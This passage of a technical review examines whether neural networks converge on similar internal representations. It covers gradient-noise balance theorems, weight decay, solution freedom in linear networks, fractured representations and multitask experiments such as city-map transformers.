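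E[hhᵀ] ∝ E[ggᵀ],

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden vector h. The layer has to vary most in the directions in which the loss gradient varies most.

Now let A be the whole map from the original x to the hidden layer, and B the whole map from the hidden layer to the output. At a minimum of the loss, BA = V and the remaining error is pure noise. If Σₓ and Σ_ε are the covariance matrices of the inputs and the noise, the balance condition becomes

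AΣₓAᵀ ∝ BᵀΣ_εB.

These two equations determine A up to rotation and scale. Every hidden layer of both networks has the same solution because the equations do not contain the view, the fixed matrices, the depth of the network or the position of the layer.

### An example with two modes

Suppose a task has two inputs and two outputs, and each output depends on only one input. Call each input and its output a mode. In each mode, v is the strength of the target (the factor that turns the input into the output), s is the variance of the input and e is the variance of the noise. A two-layer network solves the task with one hidden neuron per mode, whose incoming weight a and outgoing weight b satisfy ab = v. The weights between different modes are zero, but training could change them, so their gradients count towards the penalty.

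The gradient of an incoming weight contains the noise in one output and the value of one input, and every such pairing occurs. If S is the total variance of the inputs and N the total variance of the noise, the penalty is proportional to

S × Σeb² + N × Σsa²,

where the sums run over the two modes. Minimizing it while keeping ab = v gives a hidden variance of

sa² = v√(es) × √(S/N).

The factor √(S/N) is the same for both modes, so the relative variance of each mode depends only on v√(es). Weight decay instead minimizes a² + b², which makes a² equal to v and the hidden variance equal to v·s.

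Suppose every v, s and e starts at 1. Doubling the first input raises s in the first mode to 4. It also halves the strength the network needs to produce the same output, so v in that mode falls to 1/2.

| First mode : second mode | v | s | Hidden variance with gradient penalty | Hidden variance with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| First input doubled | 1/2 : 1 | 4 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 2 : 1 |

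A network trained on the original inputs and one trained on the rescaled inputs have a CKA of 1 with the gradient penalty, compared with 0.95 with weight decay. Multiplying an input by any factor divides v by that factor and multiplies √s by it, so v√(es) doesn't change.

This result depends on the weights between modes, even though they end up at zero. In a network without them, the penalty for each mode would be proportional to es(a² + b²) and would select the same weights as weight decay.

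### What weight decay does

Under weight decay, the view has less effect on deeper layers. In a network of D layers trained on the rescaled inputs, the ratio of the hidden variances at layer i is 4^((D − i)/D). With ten layers, the ratio is 3.5 at the first layer and 1.15 at the ninth.

Training often combines noisy gradients with weight decay, and the solution then lies between the ones that each would select alone. Suppose the weight penalty is γ times the sum of the squared weights, both penalties are small, and each step uses one example. In the rescaled case, the ratio of the hidden variances is 1.15 if γ equals η and 1.63 if γ is ten times η.

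Weight decay prevents alignment only between networks with different views. It can produce alignment between networks with the same view, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove for linear autoencoders in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They trained pairs of these networks on separate samples from one source and counted a pair as agreeing if its CKA was at least 0.99. Under gradient descent without a penalty, none of the 48 pairs agreed at any finite sample size, and none of 500 pairs agreed in the limit of infinite data. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably at sample sizes of 4,096 or more.

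Shi and colleagues found a similar effect in nonlinear image networks when they compared the nine-coordinate layer just before the output. With weight decay and 250,000 training images, the relative distances between images matched in all 96 pairs, within a tolerance set in advance. This fits evidence that regularization makes recurrent networks more alike. Weight decay could therefore raise or lower alignment, depending on whether the networks receive the same inputs.

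### Six ways the alignment can break

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* gives six conditions under which perfect alignment fails:

- Weight decay makes the hidden layers depend on the view, as in the example.
- Gradient flow, the limit in which the steps are infinitely small from the outset, has no gradient penalty. In each mode, a² − b² keeps its starting value throughout training. If v and s are 1, a network that starts with a difference of 0 ends with a hidden variance of 1, and a network that starts with a difference of 3 ends with 3.3.
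- Transforming the labels changes the representation. Doubling the first label doubles v and quadruples e in that mode, so the ratio of the hidden variances becomes 4:1.
- Training may stop at a saddle point or local minimum. At a saddle point of a deep linear network, the network has learned only some of the modes.
- The data may differ in content. If each view contains a feature that the other lacks, and the labels depend on those features, the networks learn different things.
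- The aligned solution may be too sharp. Gradient descent with steps of size η becomes unstable where the curvature of the loss exceeds about 2/η, a limit known as the edge of stability. If a view stretches some inputs far more than others, the curvature at the aligned solution can be above this limit.

The theorem requires the two networks to have the same labels, though their inputs can differ by any invertible matrix. A vision model that names objects and a language model that predicts words have different targets, so the theorem does not explain why they align.

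The shared representation also depends on the noise. If the noise variance in the first output rises from 1 to 4, the first mode gets twice as much hidden variance as the second, even though the relation between inputs and outputs hasn't changed. Two networks could therefore learn the same relation but form different representations because one was trained on noisier labels.

### A rival to simplicity bias, or a version of it?

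Ziyin and colleagues argue that none of the three causes in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* applies here. The networks learn a single task. All the solutions compute the same function, so they have the same capacity and are equally simple. The remaining explanation is the symmetry of the loss, which connects these solutions, and a training method that favours some of them over others.

Capacity still matters, because the theorem requires a minimum width. A network that is too narrow keeps only the strongest modes. If the modes have strengths of 3, 2 and 1 (after adjusting for input variance and noise) and a network has room for only two, its alignment with a wide network is √(13/14), or 0.96. With ten equally strong modes and room for five, the alignment is 0.71. Once the network is wide enough for all the modes, further width makes no difference.

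Simplicity bias is more closely related, because that hypothesis relies mainly on implicit regularization, and *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* attributes convergence in this model entirely to one form of it, the gradient penalty. The paper describes the penalty as encouraging simple hidden vectors and gradients, where simple means small. The penalty also removes unused features, such as x₃ in the representation (x₁, x₂, 3x₃). The gradient of an outgoing weight is the error multiplied by the neuron's activity, so an active neuron adds to the penalty even if its outgoing weights are zero.

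But under the simplicity bias hypothesis, the bias strengthens as networks grow, whereas in the theorem, size stops mattering beyond the minimum width. Small weights are also a standard measure of simplicity, and in this model a preference for them makes the representations of networks with different views diverge. The theorem is therefore a precise version of the hypothesis only if "simple" means having small gradients. It contributes mainly to the part of the argument about hidden layers, because a preference for simple functions does not favor either of two networks that compute the same function.

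The kind of noise matters too. In *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026) study training with white noise, which perturbs all the weights equally at all times. Without weight decay, two weights in series drift along the curve where their product is constant and never settle into a balance.

White noise can still affect which function a network computes. In linear networks with square weight matrices, it favours functions that are closer to low rank, but it does not determine the hidden layer. In a simulated ReLU network, the probability that the output was zero for every input rose towards one, even as the loss increased. Portilheiro and colleagues interpret these changes in the function as a simplicity bias. The theorem describes a different effect, in which noise determines the hidden layer without changing the function.

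### From linear networks to real ones

ReLU breaks most of the symmetry that the proof relies on, but scaling a neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor still leaves the output unchanged. Ziyin and colleagues prove that the gradients of each ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights also balance, which fixes the neuron's scale. Their matrix condition on the gradients applies to the query and key matrices of attention layers, because only the product of those matrices affects the output. They do not solve for the resulting representation in either case.

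In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study how a nonlinear network with one hidden layer can change without altering the function it computes. The changes they consider affect the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. They prove that, for a given ReLU function, choosing the smallest weights usually leaves only one possible kernel, whatever the width. This suggests that regularization can also determine the geometry of nonlinear networks, but the result concerns weight norm rather than gradient noise. It also assumes that the networks compute the same function, which two real networks rarely do.

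The assumption about noise is less realistic. Some photographs are harder to label than others, and some words harder to predict, so a real network's errors depend on its input. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* acknowledges that perfect alignment then fails. The misalignment can be small. In the example with two modes, suppose that the inputs follow a normal distribution and that the noise in the first label has variance x₁², which still averages 1, where x₁ is the original first input. Doubling the first input then changes the ratio of the hidden variances from 1:1 to 1.14:1, compared with 2:1 under weight decay.

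If a network fits every training label exactly, the gradient of each example is zero at the minimum. The penalty is then zero too, so it can no longer favour one solution over another. A classifier that memorizes its training images comes close to this, although noise earlier in training may already have moved its weights towards balance. A language model that sees most of its text only once always has some errors left, so its penalty stays above zero.

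Ziyin and colleagues tested the prediction by training pairs of six-layer networks on images of handwritten digits, with the second network's images multiplied by a random matrix. They report perfect alignment between every pair of layers, in both linear networks and networks with tanh activations. However, they trained the networks with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, whereas the theorem assumes one step size for all weights.

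In further experiments with two-layer ReLU networks, alignment disappeared under strong weight decay, as the theory predicts. During training, alignment followed the fall in the gradient penalty more closely than the fall in the loss. It did not depend on batch size, the number of examples per step. The theory predicts this only for networks that have finished training, because larger batches average out more of the noise, which weakens the pull towards balance and should slow alignment. The batch-size result would therefore also be expected if something other than noise produced the alignment.

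Real networks also differ from the aligned solution that the theorem predicts, in which every layer matches every other because the middle layers only rotate and rescale their input. CKA almost always found the corresponding layer in Balogh and Jelasity's ResNets, so the layers of those networks must differ from one another.

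## The case that equal performance leaves representations free

The loss does not determine a network's hidden layers. The theorem on training noise starts from this fact, which is also the sceptics' main argument. If equally good networks can encode their inputs in almost any way, good performance alone is no reason to expect similar representations. Similar representations may also be poor evidence of similar abilities.

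### Four classes of solution in a linear network

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out exactly how much freedom a network with two linear layers has when its training error is as low as possible. The network computes W₂W₁x, so its hidden vector is W₁x. They consider every pair of weight matrices that minimizes squared error on the training data, regardless of how the network got them. They assume only that the hidden layer is wide enough not to limit what the network can compute.

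The analysis divides the input space into three kinds of direction. Relevant directions affect the correct output, irrelevant ones occur in the training data but don't affect it, and unobserved ones never occur in the training data. The hidden layer has to carry the relevant directions, but it can stretch and mix them. It can also carry irrelevant directions, and mix them with relevant ones, as long as the second layer can cancel out the irrelevant ones.

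Suppose again that a network has to report x₁ and x₂, and that x₃ is irrelevant. Its hidden layer could be (x₁ + 5x₃, x₂, x₃), because the second layer can subtract five times the third unit from the first. This network produces the same outputs as one whose hidden layer is (x₁, x₂), yet the CKA between the two hidden layers is about 0.05. A linear map recovers all of (x₁, x₂) from the larger layer, but the best linear map from (x₁, x₂) to the larger layer explains only 7 per cent of that layer's variance.

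Braun and colleagues sort the solutions into four classes by what they minimize besides the training error. In the table, X is the matrix of all training inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

| Class | Also minimizes | Output in unobserved directions | Kernel on training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | free | almost free |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | fixed | almost free |
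| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | free | fixed |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | fixed | fixed |

A network's function and its representation can each be free or fixed, and all four combinations occur. Least-squares networks all give the same output for every input, but their kernels can be almost unrelated. Networks with minimum representation norm have the same kernel on the training inputs but can respond differently to new ones. The same hidden layer can also support entirely different functions, because the second layer can change while the first stays the same.

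To illustrate this freedom, Braun and colleagues trained a network to output the place of each of 16 items, such as a pea, in a hierarchy of living things and objects. They found a least-squares solution in which the table of hidden activities, drawn as a picture, looks like an elephant. Its kernel is highly structured, but in a way unrelated to the hierarchy. When the representation norm is minimized, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar hidden vectors.

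Minimum representation norm and minimum weight norm each fix the kernel, but they fix different ones. With minimum representation norm, the kernel is the matrix square root of the output kernel, so it depends only on the network's outputs for the training inputs. With minimum weight norm, it also depends on the scale of the inputs. If a network has to output x₁ and x₂ but receives x₁ multiplied by ten, the two hidden variances are equal under minimum representation norm and in the ratio 10:1 under minimum weight norm. The CKA between the two solutions is then 0.77, although they compute the same function.

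This is a problem for the usual similarity measures. In simulations, Braun and colleagues ran random walks through the solutions in each class and compared the networks' hidden layers. Linear predictivity depended mainly on the class, and networks that computed the same function scored only slightly higher on average than networks that computed different ones. Least-squares solutions best predicted other networks' hidden layers, because they tend to carry irrelevant directions as well as relevant ones. When they instead correlated the hidden-layer distances between inputs, the scores for least-squares networks rose and fell unpredictably during the walk, even between networks with the same function.

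### What robustness can restrict

If so many representations work, some other advantage might explain why real networks don't use arbitrary ones. Better generalization is an obvious candidate, but in the linear network it doesn't help. The error on new data depends only on the product W₂W₁, and many hidden layers give the same product. Robustness to noisy inputs fails for the same reason. If independent noise of variance σ² disturbs every input coordinate, the expected loss rises by

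(σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖².

This selects the least-squares solutions, whose kernels are still almost free.

Noise in the weights is different. An error in a second-layer weight does damage in proportion to the hidden activity it multiplies, while an error in a first-layer weight reaches the output through the second-layer weights. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss therefore rises in proportion to

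‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

plus a constant. Only the solutions with minimum representation norm make this as small as possible, so the networks most robust to weight noise all have the same kernel. In the example with x₁ and x₂, suppose that the noise gives equal weight to the average squared length of the hidden vector and to the squared second-layer weights. Their sum is 4 for the hidden layer (x₁, x₂) and 55 for (x₁ + 5x₃, x₂, x₃), so the same small errors in the weights do almost 14 times as much damage to the second network.

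This result shows which solutions are most robust, but not that training finds them. In the white-noise model of Portilheiro and colleagues, for instance, weights in series never settled into a balance without weight decay.

Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classified handwritten digits. They adjusted the trained network until its hidden activities for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, while its predicted labels for the whole training set stayed the same. In a stricter test, they changed networks in four ways that preserve the function on the data:

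- rescaling a neuron's incoming weights and reversing the change in its outgoing weights
- adding neurons whose outgoing weights are zero
- duplicating neurons and halving their outgoing weights
- changing the input weights in directions that the training images never use

None of these changes raised the test error when there was almost no noise. With noise in the weights, error rose faster in the rescaled and enlarged networks than in the originals, although duplication raised it less because the errors in the copies partly averaged out. With noise in the inputs, only the fourth change made the network worse. The linear results therefore seem to carry over, at least to small networks and these changes.

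### One skull, two networks

The elephants are artificial constructions, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that arose from actual searches. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by turning each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre into a colour. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the site mutated and recombined the networks behind them to make the next set. There was no target picture, and one line of descent happened to lead to a skull.

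Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an ordinary layered network without changing its computations. They then used gradient descent to train a network with the same layout from random weights to reproduce the skull, which it did almost perfectly. Because the only inputs are pixel positions, each neuron's activity over all inputs can be drawn as a picture, so the whole representation is visible.

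In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network has no such symmetry before its output layer. Its neurons show irregular patches of fine detail that combine into a skull only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the same regularity separately in several places, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. The ideal is the opposite, a unified factored representation.

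Small changes to the weights made the difference visible in the output. In the evolved network, varying one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and varying another made it wink, while the rest of the face stayed coherent. In the trained network, varying a weight distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry. The results were similar for a butterfly and an apple, and one weight in the evolved apple network swung only the stem.

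A difference in coordinates doesn't seem to explain the contrast. When Kumar and colleagues redrew the trained network's activity along its principal components, the directions of greatest variance, it looked only slightly more orderly. They also varied weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and again only the evolved network changed coherently. Networks that used ReLU instead of Picbreeder's unusual mixture of activation functions were also fractured.

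The experiment is incomplete evidence against convergence. It compares two very different kinds of search, so it doesn't establish that two networks trained with gradient descent would differ from each other. It also relies on inspecting pictures rather than on a similarity score. Finally, every training step used all the pixels, which removed the small-batch noise that might have favoured some solutions over others.

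Kumar and colleagues present the extension to large models as a conjecture, and their evidence for it is indirect. For example, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it used separate mechanisms for the same operation. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, which could mean either that its arithmetic had become unified or that separate mechanisms now covered more cases. Kumar and colleagues also accept that features of modern architectures may already reduce the problem.

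A fractured representation can matter even when the output is perfect. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained networks to change one part of a picture, for example by opening a mouth, and then to change it back, and measured the damage to the rest. On four such tasks, evolved networks retained the rest of the picture much better than networks trained from scratch. When the change was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, both kinds of network forgot badly. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks increased forgetting in every task, and adding more increased it further. In these small networks, extra capacity gave retraining more ways to break up an orderly representation.

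### Similar representations, different abilities

The reverse case would be networks that encode inputs alike but differ in what they can do. In *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this in three families of language models: Pythia, Mamba and RWKV-4. The models have 70 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. Pythia models are transformers, which can access every earlier token in their context, while Mamba and RWKV models compress earlier tokens into a state of fixed size.

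To test retrieval, Chen and colleagues placed facts in filler text up to 1,900 tokens long and asked models to repeat one exactly. They measured alignment with the mutual nearest-neighbour score, using ten neighbours and 1,024 short texts, and took the best match over all pairs of layers. Alignment between model families rose with model size, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* predicts, and exceeded 0.7, far above chance. Retrieval accuracy still differed greatly between families. With 16 facts and the target early in the text, the Pythia model of about 2.8 billion parameters answered correctly 34.5 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a Mamba model of similar size and zero for RWKV.

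Across 74 pairs of models from different families, pairs with higher alignment tended to have larger gaps in retrieval performance, with a rank correlation of +0.48. The correlation was still +0.30 after Chen and colleagues controlled for the average size of the two models. If alignment brought equal ability, the correlation should be negative.

The positive sign is weaker evidence than it looks. Two models that both fail the test have a gap near zero even if they are very different. If small models mostly fail and only large Pythia models retrieve well, both the gap and alignment will grow with size. Controlling for average size may not remove this effect entirely. The pairs also overlap. The numbers of pairs (30, 24 and 20) match pairing every model with every model in the other families, in which case all 74 pairs come from 15 models. Taking the best match over layers favours deeper models,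 which have more layers to choose from. Because these are existing models, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of architecture.

Chen and colleagues support their explanation of the gap with a controlled experiment on small networks. A network whose memory was a state of 64 numbers failed 99.4 per cent of the time when it had to retrieve one of 128 facts. With one added attention layer, which gave it access to the earlier tokens, the network made almost no errors after enough training. A fixed-size state can hold only a limited amount of information, however well the network represents each sentence.

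None of this contradicts the claim that competent models become alike, because that claim doesn't imply that models which are alike are equally competent. A result that Chen and colleagues cite from Usama and Chang is harder to reconcile with the claim. The CKA between models was 0.90 on problems that all of them failed and 0.83 on problems they solved, whereas the Anna Karenina scenario would suggest more agreement on the solved ones.

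### Does training use the freedom?

Defenders of convergence can accept that equally good solutions with different representations exist but deny that training reaches many of them. The ReLU network's representation looked like an elephant only because Braun and colleagues optimized it to. Before that, after ordinary training from small weights, it had reflected the digit classes. Many of the alternative solutions also depend on spare or duplicated neurons, which the theorems for minimal networks exclude by assumption. Braun and colleagues themselves suggest that selection for robustness to weight noise, or regularization that favours small norms, could explain why artificial and biological networks come to share representations.

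The reply is plausible, but accepting it means giving up the simplest argument for convergence, which is that performance alone determines the representation. Something else must then determine it, and networks whose training favors different solutions can end up with different representations, as the two fixed kernels illustrate.

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a preference can change. The researchers trained a second network to compress the first network's hidden activities through a narrow middle layer and reconstruct them, and they penalized the first network for the reconstruction error. With this penalty, gradient descent produced almost the same butterfly as before but with much more regular activity inside, so an orderly representation may not require open-ended search. The penalty also helped a small transformer learn division modulo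 97. With weight decay in both cases, the median run with the penalty reached 99 per cent accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the training steps that the median run without it needed. Pressure to generalize might therefore favour regular representations in nonlinear networks, even though it has no such effect in the linear one. However, ordinary gradient descent did not find the regular butterfly without the penalty.

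A second reply is that the toy cases involve too few tasks for the multitask scaling hypothesis to apply. This is somewhat persuasive for the skull example, since a network that draws a single picture can treat its two halves as unrelated. Kumar and colleagues ask but do not test what would happen if a network had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions. It might develop a single representation of their symmetry, or its representations might become more fractured while its loss improved.

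Task breadth is a weaker answer to the linear results. If more tasks make x₃ relevant, it is no longer a spare feature. But as in the plane example, the network can still stretch the relevant directions, however many tasks it learns.

Kumar and colleagues also point out that even very large datasets contain little about new or rare subjects, so any unifying effect of broad data would be weakest for those subjects. Models could therefore represent them differently while agreeing closely about everyday photographs and captions, which most alignment tests use.

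## Experiments on the number of tasks

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Core Francisco Park tests the multitask scaling hypothesis fairly directly in an experiment with maps. The experiment compares networks that have no task in common and increases the number of tasks that each one learns. Kumar and colleagues did not test the related question of whether learning to draw more skulls would make a network's representations more orderly.

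### Seven tasks on one map

Park took the coordinates of 5,075 cities and treated them as points on a flat map. Small transformers then learned to answer questions about the cities without ever receiving the coordinates. A city appears only as a random number, in lines of text such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which gives the distance between two cities. The networks learn to predict these lines one character at a time. There are seven tasks:

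- the distance between two cities
- the area of the triangle formed by three cities
- the angle formed by three cities
- the compass direction from one city to another
- the perimeter of a polygon of cities
- whether a city lies inside the area enclosed by several others
- whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others

Networks trained on only one task arranged the cities in very different ways. When Park plotted the cities along the directions of greatest variance, they formed threads in the distance network, a two-dimensional sheet in the angle network, separate clusters in the compass network and a diffuse cloud in the "inside" network. In the fifth of the six layers, the CKA between networks trained on different tasks was as low as 0.48. Networks trained on the same task from different seeds also varied considerably.

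A network trained only on the crossing task could not learn it. Its loss stayed high and its answers were little better than guesses. But a network trained on crossing together with any one of the other tasks learned both. Park suggests that the second task leads the network to learn where the cities are, which it can then use for the crossing task.

Park tested for convergence by comparing networks trained on sets of tasks that did not overlap. Average CKA rose sharply from one task to two and then levelled off at about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6, while in layer 3 it was still rising at three tasks. The pattern was the same for each of three seeds. For one seed, Park trained a network on every pair and every trio of tasks, which allows 105 comparisons between pairs with no task in common and 70 between such trios. Extra tasks also reduced the differences between seeds. When two networks learned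 the same two tasks from different seeds, the average CKA was at least 0.89 for every combination tested.

A high CKA between networks of the same design can be misleading, because the design alone may produce it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports a CKA of 0.864 between models with random weights and only 0.612 between trained ones. Shared design doesn't seem to explain the high CKA here, because the network that failed to learn the crossing task had the same design as the others but a CKA near zero with them.

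### What the second task changed

In every single-task network except the crossing network, a linear function of the activity could recover the cities' coordinates with high accuracy. Those networks therefore already contained a map of the cities without a second task. According to a companion paper, *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, the second task made the map larger relative to the rest of the representation, until it dominated the directions of greatest variance. In the network trained on all seven tasks, a plot of the activity along those directions looks like a map of the world.

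Lowering the variance of features that two networks don't share is enough to raise the CKA between them. Suppose two networks both represent the same two map coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and each network also has one private feature unrelated to the other network's features. If the private features have a variance of 2, CKA is 0.33. If they have a variance of 0.5, it is 0.89. The coordinates are equally easy to recover in both cases.

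The multitask scaling hypothesis does not fully explain why the map grows, because a network could perform two tasks with a small map and large private features if its later layers adjusted for the difference. Perhaps the map grows because every task uses it, while each private feature helps with only one. Park leaves the question open.

The experiment also doesn't separate the number of tasks from the variety of the data. Every network processed 42 million lines of text during training, including repeats, but Park generated one million distinct lines per task, so networks with more tasks processed more distinct lines and processed each one fewer times.

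| Tasks | Distinct lines | Times each line appears | Lines seen per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 42 | 42 million |
| 2 | 2 million | 21 | 21 million |
| 3 | 3 million | 14 | 14 million |
| 7 | 7 million | 6 | 6 million |

Park attributes the convergence to the diversity of tasks and not just to the quantity of data, because the single-task networks were also accurate and their representations had settled within roughly the first 15 per cent of training. These facts make it unlikely that the single-task networks needed more training, but they don't rule out an effect of seeing more distinct examples. Training a single-task network on three million distinct lines would test for that effect.

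All seven tasks also depend on the same two numbers for each city, which strongly favours convergence. Park used a single architecture and three seeds, and presents the result as partial evidence for the hypothesis.

### Tasks that resist integration

Networks with similar representations can still respond differently to further training. Park invented 100 new cities in the Atlantic and trained the seven-task network on questions about them from one task, mixed with some of the old questions. If the network used a single map for every task, learning the new cities' locations through one task should have helped with all the others. Training on angles improved the network's performance on the new cities in every task, but training on distances improved it only on distances.

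Adding a second task did not solve the problem. Pairs of tasks that included distance helped less than the better of the two did alone, although Park had expected them to help at least as much. A linear map fitted to the old cities also misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much when the training had included distance. A network that had learned about the new cities from the beginning placed them as accurately as any others, so their location did not cause the errors. A network with about four times as many parameters showed the same problem.

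Distance was also the task whose single-task network least resembled the others. Park calls such tasks divergent and suggests that gradient descent on them stores new information in parts of the representation that the other tasks don't use. The evidence is a correlation, and distance is the only clear case. Still, the divergence reappeared in a network that had learned all seven tasks together, so the convergence of its representation had not removed whatever made distance different.

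### Shared tasks and more tasks

Two networks can have similar representations because they learned the same tasks or because each learned many tasks. If they share a task, the same set of representations will work for both, but that set may be large. Adding tasks shrinks the set available to each network, regardless of what the other network learns.

In the plane example, learning more tasks can make networks more similar than sharing a task does. Suppose each network computes two perpendicular features of equal size, and its plane is tilted at random wherever the tasks don't determine the tilt. If both networks learn only x₁, they share their entire training objective, yet the CKA between them averages 0.75. If one learns x₁ and the other x₂, it averages about 0.63. If one learns x₁ and x₂ while the other learns x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, they have no task in common, but the CKA is 1. Large models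 trained on web text have many tasks and mostly the same ones, so their similarity could come from the number of tasks or from the overlap. Park's comparison of separate task sets avoids this problem.

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks of the same design, including image classifiers and small language models. They first varied the proportion of training examples that the two networks shared, and CKA generally rose with the overlap. They then treated each class of image, or each collection of texts, as a task and varied how many tasks the two networks shared. CKA usually rose again, but networks that shared more classes also shared more training images. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, however, CKA on new images of the familiar kinds was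 higher when the networks shared fewer classes.

Li and colleagues built a dataset in which each picture has a shape, a digit and a colour. They trained two networks on the same pictures and varied only the labels. At the lowest level of overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each learned two attributes, one of which they shared. At the highest level, both learned all three. The similarity of their representations, measured by CKA, rose with each level, so a change in labels alone can make networks more alike.

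However, networks that shared more attributes also learned more attributes each and distinguished more classes, from 8 or 10 at the lowest level to 800 at the highest. Li and colleagues attribute the result to shared tasks, but it could equally be due to more tasks or finer distinctions. Two further comparisons would help separate these explanations. Networks trained on shape alone, with different seeds, would share a task while each learned only one attribute. With a fourth attribute, such as size, two networks could learn two attributes each and share none.

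Li and colleagues also calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA, which measures how well one predicts the other. It was 0.36 for shared data, 0.57 for shared labels and 0.75 when shared data and shared classes increased together. These figures can't be used to rank the causes by strength, because a small but very regular rise in CKA can have high mutual information, and the three figures come from partly different networks and datasets.

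### When the tasks have less in common

The city tasks depend on only two numbers per city. Permutations, the possible orderings of a list, have many more properties that a task can use, such as the number of items still in their original position or the number of entries smaller than the one before. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to calculate such properties, and others to perform tasks on whole numbers, such as addition.

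The average CKA between networks that had each learned a single property of permutations was 0.14 if the properties were mathematically related and 0.09 if they were not. It was between 0.27 and 0.36 when each network had learned four properties and the two networks had none in common. The hypothesis predicts such a rise, although Meng and colleagues designed these experiments to study how related the tasks were, not the number of tasks. Even the higher values are far below those for cities, probably because different properties depend on different features of the ordering.

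Relatedness had no consistent effect on the similarity between four-property networks. The average CKA was 0.29 when no property in one set had a related property in the other, 0.27 when two did and 0.36 when all four did. It rose at every step in only one of twelve series. Meng and colleagues also compared single-property networks using different inputs. Some properties of a permutation equal a different property of its inverse, the permutation that undoes it. When the researchers gave one network a permutation and the other its inverse, the CKA between them rose. The same happened for all eight related pairs of properties when they used the appropriate transformation. Networks can therefore learn similar structure that is only partly detected by comparing them on identical inputs.

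These experiments also show why it is hard to change only the number of tasks. Each network trained for 20,000 steps with 64 examples per step, or 1.28 million examples, so a network with sixteen tasks got about a sixteenth as many examples of each task as a network with one. The whole-number transformers' accuracy on addition fell from 86 per cent with eight tasks to 35 per cent with sixteen. Researchers can keep either the total training or the training per task constant, but not both. Networks that have learned some of their tasks badly are a poor test of the hypothesis.

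Training on more tasks seemed to make the transformers' representations richer. Meng and colleagues fitted linear maps from these representations to the answers for tasks the network had never learned. As the number of training tasks increased from one to sixteen, the share of variance these maps explained rose from 0.20 to 0.37 for whole numbers. For permutations, it rose from 0.21 with one task to 0.31 with eight, and was 0.30 with sixteen. A transformer with random weights scored about 0.22 on permutations, so training on one task had added nothing that a linear map could use for the others. A simpler type of network showed no such trend on whole numbers.

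### Objectives in larger vision models

Most experiments on larger models have compared kinds of objective. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, trained 101 vision transformers on medical images, changing one factor at a time. In the main comparison, all the models learned from the same 121,135 chest X-rays. Some learned from labels to report 13 medical findings. Others used contrastive learning, reconstruction of hidden parts of the image, or self-distillation, in which a network learns to match a slowly changing average of itself.

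The researchers then compared models that differed only in their seeds, using the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 10. Among the smaller models, those trained on labels scored 0.06 and the rest scored between 0.41 and 0.65, compared with 0.004 expected by chance. Accuracy did not explain the difference. The models trained on labels were the second most accurate group, while the contrastive models, which learned by comparing altered copies of images, were the least accurate but the second most alike. In a separate test of the contrastive method, models were more alike when they shared a seed but were trained on different patients (0.78) than when they shared patients but had different seeds (0.59).

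If each finding and each hidden patch counts as a task, this supports the multitask scaling hypothesis, because the objective became broader while the X-rays stayed the same. But the objectives differ in many other ways, and nobody has counted how many independent tasks each one contains. The measure also disadvantages models trained on labels. If two X-rays show the same findings, the labels don't determine which should be closer to a third, so these models' nearest neighbours may be largely arbitrary. All the models compared also started from the same pretrained weights, although they ended up more similar to each other than to those weights.

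Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, divided the similarity table of each of 162 vision models into 50 components and measured each component's universality, meaning how consistently it recurred in the other models. The models included 25 existing networks with the same design and training images, each trained on a single task, ranging from removing noise to recognizing objects. Average universality for the groups of tasks was between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all models. It was highest for tasks that involved naming objects and scenes.

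Low universality in single-task networks fits the hypothesis, but these networks also learned from different images than most of the others. Object recognition is a single task here too, yet it led to more shared structure than denoising, so the kind of task matters as well as the number.

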